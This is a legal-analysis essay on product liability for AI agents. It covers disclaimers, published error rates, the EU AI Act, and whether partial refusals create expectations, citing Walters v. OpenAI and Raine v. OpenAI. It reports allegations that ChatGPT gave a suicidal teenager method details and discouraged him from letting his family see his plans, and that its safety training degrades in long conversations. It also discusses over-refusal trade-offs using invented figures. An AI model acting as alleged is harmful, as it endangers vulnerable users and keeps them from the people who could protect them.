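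The directive also doesn't let a manufacturer exclude or limit its liability to an injured person by contract. Britain's Consumer Protection Act has a similar rule, which covers notices too. A specific warning can still reduce what the manufacturer pays. If the woman approved after a warning from the agent that it was about to erase 40 photographs with no other copy, a court could find her partly at fault.

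### *Walters v. OpenAI*

The best-known American ruling on AI notices favoured the maker, but it was about defamation. In May 2023 the journalist Frederick Riehl asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit involving the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group. ChatGPT invented an accusation that Mark Walters, a radio host, had embezzled money from the foundation. Walters sued OpenAI in Georgia.

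Riehl had seen several notices, including one at login and one below the text box. OpenAI's court filing, available through Law360, quotes the one below the text box: "ChatGPT may produce inaccurate information about people, places, or facts." The think tank AEI notes that ChatGPT had also told Riehl it couldn't open the link to the complaint. Riehl realised within 90 minutes that the accusation was false.

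In May 2025 the court ruled for OpenAI without a trial, on three grounds. The first was that the output didn't communicate "actual facts" about Walters. As Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI, L.L.C* (2025) explains, the court relied on the notices and on Riehl's admission that he hadn't believed the accusation. The second was that Walters had not shown fault, whether carelessness or "actual malice", which means knowing that a statement is false or recklessly ignoring the possibility. The third was that Walters could recover no damages because he had conceded that the accusation caused no actual loss.

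The first ground doesn't apply to deleted photographs. A false accusation damages a reputation only if somebody believes it, so a notice that stops the reader from believing it can prevent the harm. But when an agent deletes photographs, they are lost regardless of what their owner believed about AI.

Harmful advice falls between the two. Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice* describes a suit by a pastor who says inaccurate medical advice from ChatGPT led him to delay treatment until he had a massive pulmonary embolism. The harm depended on him trusting the advice, so OpenAI could argue that its notices made his trust unreasonable. But according to the suit, this reader did believe what he read and was physically injured.

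The court's reasoning on carelessness may even help people who sue under product liability. Walters argued that OpenAI was careless to release ChatGPT when it knew the model would make things up. Goldman, in *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, quotes the court's reply that this would be "a standard of strict liability, not negligence", because a developer would be liable for any mistaken output however much care it took. That is a good answer to a negligence claim, but the woman with the lost photographs would be suing under strict liability.

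*Walters* also concerned a single reader who had seen the notices. Suppose an agent turns off the heating, the pipes burst, and water ruins the flat below. The downstairs neighbour has never used the agent or accepted its terms, so no notice on its screen could have changed what they expected.

Goldman thinks the case was too weak to learn much from, and points out that if notices were enough to defeat defamation claims, there would be nothing left to litigate. Tedone (2026), in *What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability*, expects AI companies to find it harder to rely on disclaimers, because the more people trust AI, the more likely they are to take its output as fact despite them.

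A German court has taken a different view. *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?* (Vetrugno, 2026) reports that a regional court in Munich granted an interim injunction against Google on 28 May 2026, after its AI Overviews had wrongly described a publishing house as running subscription scams. Google argued that informed users know not to trust AI blindly and can check the links. PPC Land's *Google loses host privilege for AI Overviews on three grounds in Munich* explains that the court answered with a doctrine from German press law about casual readers, who look only at the front page. According to The Decoder's *Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words* (2026), the court treated the overviews as Google's own content and refused to make users responsible for checking them.

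Google said it would appeal, according to a commentary from the Australian university UTS (2026). The two courts applied different law to different products. They also considered different readers, a journalist who knew ChatGPT's faults well in the Georgia case and someone glancing at a search page in the Munich case. A court applying the EU directive has to consider the general public, so the Munich court's reader would be more relevant to it.

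Defamation claims also continue in the United States. In July 2026 a Delaware judge let the activist Robby Starbuck sue Google over false accusations of sexual assault that its Bard chatbot allegedly made. Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026) reports that the judge relied on ordinary defamation precedents and left new questions about AI for later.

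### Four statements a maker might publish

The effect of a disclosure depends a great deal on its wording:

| Statement | Likely effect on the expected safety | If the agent turns out worse |
|---|---|---|
| "Can make mistakes" | Lowers it slightly, for ordinary mistakes | No figure to compare it with |
| "99% accurate" on a benchmark | Fixes it for the benchmark's tasks and may raise it for others | A false score, or a misleading one, can be deceptive |
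| "Destroys something valuable in one of 20,000 tasks" | Fixes it for that harm | Evidence of a defect and perhaps a broken promise |
| "Dependable" | Raises it | Hard to enforce alone, easier with specific claims |

The warning that an agent "can make mistakes" is true of every agent, so users learn nothing from it about the particular one they are using. It may stop them from claiming that a wrong date or a clumsy summary surprised them. But the warning would also be true of an agent that failed at every task, so a court can hardly find that users accepted a particular level of risk by reading it.

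A benchmark score doesn't show how serious an agent's failures will be. Someone who gave a 99% accurate agent ten tasks a day would see about 36 failures a year, which could be badly named files or lost photographs. The user's own tasks may also be much harder than the benchmark's, so the agent could fail more often. In a case against Workado, for example, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) alleged in April 2025 that the company's tool for detecting AI-written text, advertised as 98% accurate, was right only 53% of the time on general material. A maker that publishes a score would be wise to add what the test counted and how ordinary use differs.

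A stated rate for a specific harmful act is most likely to lower the standard under a pure consumer expectations test, because it describes the harm that happened. Under the risk-utility test, the same rate can hurt the maker, because it shows that the maker knew about the losses and gives jurors the probability they need for Hand's formula. In the earlier worked example, anyone who knew the rate, the number of tasks and the average loss could calculate that the agent was destroying $400,000 worth of property a month, and compare that with the cost of adding a recycle bin. This gives makers a reason not to publish the rate, but a maker that hides a known danger risks liability for failing to warn, and the figures will probably come out before trial anyway.

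If the published rate is one loss in 20,000 tasks but the true rate is one in 10,000, the maker could quickly see the error in its records. Over ten million tasks, there would be about 1,000 losses instead of the expected 500, and chance alone would rarely move the total by more than about 45. A single user could not detect the difference. For someone who runs ten tasks a day, the chance of at least one loss in a year is about 17% at the published rate and 31% at the true one, so a user who has a loss learns little about which rate is right.

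Victims would still have to connect their loss to the false figure. Half of the 1,000 losses would have happened even if the figure had been true, so a victim can't show from the numbers alone that theirs was one of the other 500. A victim has a better claim if they can show they would have made a backup or chosen another agent had they known the real rate.

Advertising can raise the level of safety the law requires. Under comment f to section 2 of the Restatement (Third), jurors may consider expectations created by how a maker portrays and markets its product. One word like "dependable" won't raise the standard far, but "Leave it alone with your files overnight" might, because it implies that users don't need to watch. If the maker also puts "can make mistakes" in small print, the two messages conflict, and it would be odd to hold users to the one the maker made harder to notice.

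### Broken promises and deceptive marketing

A specific claim can create liability even when the product has no defect. Under the Uniform Commercial Code, which nearly every US state has adopted for sales of goods, a seller's statement of fact about the goods becomes an express warranty if it is part of the basis of the bargain. The seller doesn't have to use the word "warranty", and the buyer doesn't have to prove carelessness. Praise doesn't count, so calling a product "dependable" would probably not create a warranty on its own, but a stated error rate of one in 20,000 might.

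Express warranty can also cover financial loss, which product liability usually leaves out. Someone whose agent paid the wrong person could base a claim on a published rate of wrong payments if the true rate was higher. But the code applies to goods, and courts disagree about whether it covers software that people use online. Subscription terms also often limit how much a customer can recover.

A maker's liability for a false safety claim can be even broader when someone is physically hurt. In *Crocker v. Winthrop Laboratories* (1974), a drug company had told doctors that its painkiller was not addictive. A patient became addicted and died. The Texas Supreme Court held the company liable even though the company couldn't have foreseen the patient's unusual susceptibility. By the same reasoning, a maker that advertised an agent as unable to delete files permanently could be liable for a deletion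 that no test would have revealed.

Texas law protects sellers of common products that everyone knows to be unsafe, such as alcohol, tobacco and oysters, but not against claims for breach of an express warranty. A seller who promised that a danger was absent therefore can't defend such a claim by showing that the public knew about the danger. For AI, UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product* notes that the proposed AI LEAD Act would allow express warranty claims.

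In Europe, the directive does not affect warranty claims under national law (recital 9). Separate EU rules require digital content and services to perform as consumers can reasonably expect, taking into account the trader's advertising.

Regulators can act on an advertised error rate before anyone is hurt. In September 2024 the Texas attorney general settled with Pieces Technologies, which sold hospitals an AI system that summarised patients' records. The company had advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than one in 100,000, and the attorney general alleged that its figures were probably inaccurate. The company denied wrongdoing but agreed that its marketing would explain how it defined and calculated such figures. The definition matters as much as the number, because a company could lower its rate without changing the software, for example by counting a wrong dose as "severe"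 only when it put a patient in hospital.

### Accuracy figures under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act will require providers of "high-risk" AI systems, including many used for hiring, credit or medical care, to publish accuracy figures. Article 15 requires these systems to be appropriately accurate and to perform consistently throughout their life. Providers must state the accuracy levels and the metrics they used in the system's instructions. Under Article 13, the instructions must give the accuracy users can expect, any known circumstances that could affect it and, where appropriate, how well the system works for particular groups.

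The last item would help with the agent whose errors all fell on users with file names in a rare script, because an average alone would no longer be enough. But the Act doesn't set a minimum percentage or specify a measure, so an overall accuracy figure for a dosing agent could count a harmless spelling mistake and a fatal overdose as one error each.

A declared accuracy figure seems more likely to hold a maker to a standard than to excuse it. Under recital 31, a maker can't protect itself by declaring low accuracy. The accuracy also has to be appropriate, whatever figure the maker declares. If the system performs worse than its instructions claim, the injured person can use the difference as evidence of a defect. Under recital 46, courts should presume a defect when a product fails mandatory safety requirements. A claimant could argue that Article 15 is such a requirement, though no court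 has decided this.

Many people will never see these figures. The instructions are for deployers, which the Act defines as those who use a system under their own authority, except for personal, non-professional use. A hospital would receive the figures, but its patients might not. An agent that only tidies folders isn't high-risk, so its maker wouldn't have to declare any figures.

The duties also do not apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026 for high-risk uses such as hiring and in August 2027 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) reports that an amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. A dosing agent that counts as a medical device would probably be covered from the later date. The new product liability rules start almost twenty months before that, on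 9 December 2026. In between, a patient who received a wrong dose from such an agent would have to rely on figures that its maker chose to publish or that a court ordered it to disclose.

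## Does refusing some requests entitle people to expect refusal every time?

Users also learn what to expect from an agent from what it refuses to do. Suppose an agent manages a patient's medication schedule. Over a year, he asks it to add ten medicines, each of which would be dangerous with a drug he already takes. It refuses the first nine and names the danger each time, but adds the tenth without comment. He takes it and ends up in hospital.

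Now suppose a suicidal student asks an agent for information about how to die, and it refuses nine times before answering the tenth request. The patient's agent also refused nine times out of ten, but the patient was relying on the refusals, while the student was hoping for an answer.

### Why refusals fail

Developers train a model to refuse by rewarding it for declining dangerous requests and for helping with the rest. This changes the probabilities the software uses to pick each token. After enough training, a refusal becomes by far the most likely reply to a dangerous request, but other replies remain possible. The same model can therefore refuse a request nine times and answer it the tenth without any malfunction.

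Those probabilities depend on all the text so far, so a refusal can vary with the wording of a request and with what came before it. OpenAI acknowledged part of this in an August 2025 blog post quoted in the *First Amended Complaint* in *Raine v. OpenAI*. The company wrote that its safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges and that in long ones "parts of the model's safety training may degrade". ChatGPT might point someone to a suicide hotline at first and, many messages later, give an answer that its safeguards should have stopped.

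The same complaint cites test results from OpenAI's system card for GPT-5. GPT-4o, the model in the case, passed 100% of the single-prompt tests on self-harm instructions, but only 73.5% of the tests that were conversations with several turns. The longer tests may also have contained harder questions, which would explain part of the gap. These figures illustrate how much a refusal rate can depend on the test, but they are a poor guide to how often current models refuse, because OpenAI launched GPT-4o in May 2024 and has released several newer models since.

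The chance of at least one failed refusal grows with the number of requests, just as the chance of an error grows over a long task. Even if a model refuses dangerous requests 99% of the time, the chance that it answers at least one of ten such requests can be almost 10%.

A developer can make refusals more frequent, but the model will then also decline more harmless requests, which is known as over-refusal. Suppose people send an agent a million requests about medicines, of which 1,000 are dangerous. With invented rates, the trade-off might look like this:

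| Setting | Dangerous requests refused | Harmless requests refused | Dangerous requests answered | Harmless requests refused, in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 90% | 0.1% | 100 | 999 |
| Medium | 99% | 1% | 10 | 9,990 |
| Strict | 99.9% | 5% | 1 | 49,950 |

At the medium setting, about 91% of all refusals are unnecessary, because harmless requests are so much more common.

### *Raine v. OpenAI*

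*Raine* is the best-known case about safeguards that allegedly worked only some of the time. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, started using ChatGPT for schoolwork in September 2024 and died by suicide on 11 April 2025. His parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in August 2025.

In their original *Complaint* (2025), the Raines allege that ChatGPT became their son's closest confidant and gave him detailed information about suicide methods, sometimes along with crisis resources. They say OpenAI's moderation system flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm, 23 of them with more than 90% confidence, but nothing ended the conversations, alerted his parents or directed him to a human. According to the amended complaint, the last photograph he uploaded scored 0% for self-harm risk, even though his earlier messages should have made its meaning obvious.

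The Raines also blame OpenAI's Model Spec, the public document that sets out how its models should behave. They allege that it instructed ChatGPT to refuse self-harm requests, but also to "assume best intentions" and not to ask users to clarify their intent. It allegedly required ChatGPT to refuse requests for copyrighted material outright, but only to take extra care with requests about suicide.

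The amended complaint also alleges that OpenAI loosened its rules over time. Its 2022 guidelines required the model to decline to discuss self-harm, while the May 2024 version required it to stay in the conversation and offer support. Such a change is defensible because a suicidal person may be worse off if the chatbot refuses to talk. But a model that continues the conversation has many more chances to give a dangerous response.

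In November 2025, OpenAI answered that ChatGPT had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times and did not cause his death, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025). OpenAI also pointed to messages in which he said he had had suicidal thoughts for years before he used ChatGPT. In *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025), OpenAI says the original complaint quoted his chats selectively. In its court answer, OpenAI also blamed his misuse of ChatGPT, because the terms of use require under-18s to have a parent's consent and forbid anyone to use ChatGPT for suicide or self-harm.

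The 100 referrals are weaker evidence than they seem, because a model can give someone the number of a crisis line and still answer the dangerous question in the same reply. The Raines allege that ChatGPT sometimes did this. The argument from the terms also has a problem, because a maker has to design for foreseeable misuse, and OpenAI's own safeguards are good evidence that it foresaw suicidal users. The argument about causation is stronger. If the full chats show that Adam's plans didn't depend on anything ChatGPT told him, the Raines could lose even if the design was defective.

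No court appears to have ruled on any of this. Tech Justice Law's *Case Update* reports that the Superior Court of California included *Raine* among the coordinated suits despite the Raines' opposition, and that the state's Judicial Council has since ordered the coordination.

### A refusal as a statement that the product is safe

The patient could argue that by refusing nine times, the agent implied that it checks every new medicine. The agent never said so, but conduct can mislead people too. If a car dealer winds back an odometer, for example, the buyer can sue for misrepresentation even if the dealer said nothing. Similarly, when an agent has named a dangerous interaction nine times, its silence the tenth time looks like approval.

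A claim for misrepresentation generally requires justified reliance. Nine refusals in a row are weak statistical grounds for reliance, because they are consistent, at 95% confidence, with an agent that misses up to 28% of dangerous combinations. But hardly any patient would do that calculation, and the maker probably has a much better estimate of the true rate from thousands of examples. It seems unfair to let the maker argue that the patient should have worked out from nine refusals that the agent might miss some combinations.

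The student can't argue this, because he didn't rely on the agent to refuse. His parents might have relied on it, if they let him use it because they believed it was safe. In their claim about missing warnings, the Raines similarly say that ordinary parents could not have foreseen the danger, especially because OpenAI marketed ChatGPT as having built-in safeguards. They also say that a proper warning would have let them supervise their son. On this account, OpenAI's marketing misled them, not the refusals, which appeared only in their son's chats.

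Some marketing claims promise more than others. On the day the Raines sued, OpenAI wrote that its "top priority is making sure ChatGPT doesn't make a hard moment worse", as quoted in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025). That statement describes an aim, and it would be hard to prove false in court.

According to the Raines, OpenAI states in its documentation that its moderation tool can detect self-harm content with up to 99.8% accuracy. This figure could mislead a parent even if it is true, because if one message in 1,000 concerns self-harm, a filter that never flags anything is 99.9% accurate.

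In November 2026 California's attorney general sued OpenAI, accusing it of making deceptive safety claims, as KSBY's *California AG calls OpenAI a 'public nuisance' in new lawsuit* (2026) reports. The eight attorneys general who sued in October made similar allegations. A court could decide any of these suits without treating a refusal itself as a statement about safety.

### A refusal as proof that a safer design was feasible

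The Raines cite refusals mainly as evidence that a safer alternative design was possible. They point out that ChatGPT would decline to reproduce the full text of a copyrighted book, and argue that OpenAI could have used the same technology to end conversations about suicide.

The comparison with copyright shows that OpenAI could make its product refuse some requests, but it is weaker evidence of how well the product could recognise a suicidal user. A request for the full text of a named book is easy to identify, and refusing it by mistake does little harm. Messages about suicide are harder to interpret because they may come from a novelist, a worried friend or a nurse, and a refusal could harm some suicidal people who need someone to talk to.

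In the student's case, the nine refusals are better evidence than any refusal about copyright because they concerned the same subject and person. The agent evidently could recognise the danger. But the refusals don't prove that the maker could have trained the model to refuse every time without making it useless for other people. By the tenth request, though, the software has a record of the other nine, and ordinary code can count them. The maker could switch to the strict setting for users whose requests have already triggered several refusals, and keep the medium setting for everyone else. This would avoid most of the unnecessary refusals that the strict setting adds.

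The Raines' figures suggest the same kind of design. They allege that 181 of Adam's messages scored above 50% for self-harm and that the number flagged each week rose from two or three in December 2024 to more than 20 by April 2025. If that is right, OpenAI's filter was already accurate enough to show that something was wrong, but the company needed a rule for what to do when the flags accumulated. OpenAI could reply that many of those flags were false alarms, or that a stricter response would have driven him away from help. Both replies concern the drawbacks of a stricter design, which the risk-utility test is meant to weigh.

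The patient's nine refusals prove less because they concerned nine different medicines, and the tenth interaction may have been much rarer than the others. Even if an agent can detect the common dangerous interactions, there may be no feasible way to make it detect them all. But if the maker could have connected the agent to a standard database of drug interactions, the patient can propose that as the alternative without relying on the refusals.

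### A refusal as a task the maker has taken on

American law rarely requires anyone to protect a stranger, but someone who chooses to do so generally has to use reasonable care. In *Erie Railroad v. Stewart* (1930), a railway kept a watchman at a level crossing. A train hit a truck after the watchman failed to give a timely warning, and a passenger in the truck sued. A federal appeals court held the railway liable because travellers who knew about the watchman could take the lack of a warning as a sign that it was safe to cross.

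The patient is in much the same position as the passenger. The patient knew the agent usually warned him, so he took its silence as a sign that the medicine was safe. Section 323 of the Restatement (Second) covers people who rely on a protective service in this way. It also covers people whom a careless attempt at protection puts in greater danger.

The student fits neither description well. He didn't rely on the refusals, and an agent that refuses nine times and then answers leaves him no worse off than one that never refuses. The Raines make a more serious allegation, that ChatGPT discouraged their son from letting his family see signs of his plans, which could have increased his danger. But that would be harmful conduct by ChatGPT rather than a failure to protect him, so an ordinary negligence claim could cover it without arguing that OpenAI had taken on the task of protecting him.

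The theory could matter more when a maker argues that it had no duty. The law firm Tyson & Mendes predicted that OpenAI would say it had no duty to prevent a user's suicide and had never taken on the role of a caregiver. Law360 reported that OpenAI made a no-duty argument in the Florida State University litigation. A plaintiff could answer that a company that monitors messages for danger and sends people to crisis lines has already taken on part of that role.

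Still, this theory requires only reasonable care. A maker that tested its refusals properly and fixed the failures it found would not be liable just because one dangerous request got through.

The railway could also have withdrawn the watchman and told people. A maker that relaxes a refusal rule in an update could likewise tell its users. This would help the patient more than most users, because he has had a year to get used to the agent's checks and wouldn't otherwise know that they had changed.

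### A refusal as no promise at all

A maker would prefer to say that each refusal answers one request and implies nothing about the next. OpenAI's admission that its safeguards can weaken supports this view, at least for people who have read the admission. The view also fits how the software works, since the model generates each reply afresh.

But a maker can be liable without having promised anything. In many American states, a bar may have to pay if it serves an obviously drunk customer who then injures someone. A bar that turns a customer away nine times hasn't promised to do so a tenth time, but it will have trouble denying that its staff knew the customer was drunk.

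Likewise, the refusals the student received don't entitle him to a tenth, but they are evidence that the maker's system had detected the danger before it answered. A court could then judge the answer as if it had been given to the first request, except that the maker can no longer say the danger was hard to see.

The argument that refusing some requests doesn't promise refusal every time is less convincing in the patient's case. The agent's job was to keep a safe medication schedule, and a check users can't rely on at all is of little use to them. If the maker wanted the patient to treat the refusals as occasional help, it should have told him.

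### Published rules of behaviour

Some makers publish rules for how their models should behave, such as OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution for its model Claude. These rules might entitle people to expect more than the refusals themselves do. Under Anthropic's constitution, for example, Claude should refer people to emergency services or give them basic safety information when life is at risk, even if the business using the model has restricted it to other subjects.

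These documents are good evidence of what a product is meant to do, and therefore of whether it has malfunctioned. If a model encourages suicide despite a rule never to do so, its maker can hardly call that the intended behaviour.

These documents are weaker evidence of what ordinary consumers expect, because few consumers have read them. Both companies also warn that their models may not always behave as the documents describe. Under the EU standard, it matters less whether anyone has read the rules. A European judge could reasonably treat a published rule as part of how the company presents its product, though the company's warning about imperfect training would count too.

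The rules alone should not set the standard. On the Raines' account, OpenAI wrote a firmer rule for copyrighted text than for suicide. If people were entitled only to what the rules promise, they could expect more reliable protection for publishers than for suicidal teenagers. The Raines allege that the Model Spec's conflicting instructions were themselves a design defect. They don't treat the document as a promise, so their argument works even if no user has ever heard of it.

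### What users infer

There is very little direct evidence about what people infer from refusals. Researchers could show people an agent that refuses none, three or nine dangerous requests, then ask how likely it is to refuse the next one. They should also test whether people take an answer after several refusals as a sign that the request was safe.

Research on news headlines suggests that refusing some dangerous requests might lead people to expect an agent to refuse them all. In 2020 the psychologist Gordon Pennycook and colleagues found that when some false headlines carried warnings, people were more inclined to believe the false headlines that didn't. They called this the implied truth effect. Medicines differ from headlines, but a patient whose agent has explained nine dangerous interactions has, if anything, more reason to take its silence as a sign of safety, because the patient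 asked it to check and readers of a news feed haven't asked anyone.

Refusals could also have the opposite effect. A user who has had many harmless requests refused may decide that the agent refuses almost at random, and then learn nothing from either a refusal or an answer. Which effect is stronger probably depends on how often the agent refuses harmless requests and whether it explains its refusals.

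### The incentive problem

If every refusal raised the standard of safety, makers would face something like Geistfeld's perfection tax. A cautious maker might then drop its check for drug interactions or stop mentioning its safeguards.

Other makers might move to the strict setting. In the example above, going from medium to strict prevents nine dangerous answers and adds 39,960 unnecessary refusals, or 4,440 for each dangerous answer prevented. If an unnecessary refusal takes two minutes of the user's time, worth $1 at $30 an hour, the cost is $4,440 per dangerous answer prevented. If one dangerous answer in 1,000 leads to a death, the strict setting costs about $4.4 million per death prevented, well below the roughly $13 million at which US transport officials value preventing one. If only one in 10,000 leads to a death, the cost is $44 million and the strict setting looks excessive. These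 figures leave out people whom a refusal harms, such as a carer who needs a dose quickly.

If refusals never raised the standard, makers would have an incentive to win users' trust with a safeguard that works most of the time, because they would bear no responsibility for that trust when the safeguard failed. A partial safeguard can be worse than none, because the patient might have asked a pharmacist about the tenth medicine if the agent had never warned him about the others.

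The first problem is smallest for well-known dangers. A maker can't escape a claim about suicide by removing its safeguards, because the lack of them would itself be a design defect. The problem is more serious for checks that courts don't yet expect, such as a general-purpose agent's check for drug interactions. Treating the resulting refusals as a promise could persuade the maker to remove a check that helps most users.

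In the patient's case, the maker could reduce both problems with little effort by having the agent tell the patient what it has checked. Before the agent adds the tenth medicine, ordinary code could look for a record of an interaction search and, if there was none, display "Not checked against your other medicines". The maker would then be promising only what it could deliver, and the patient would know when to call a pharmacist.
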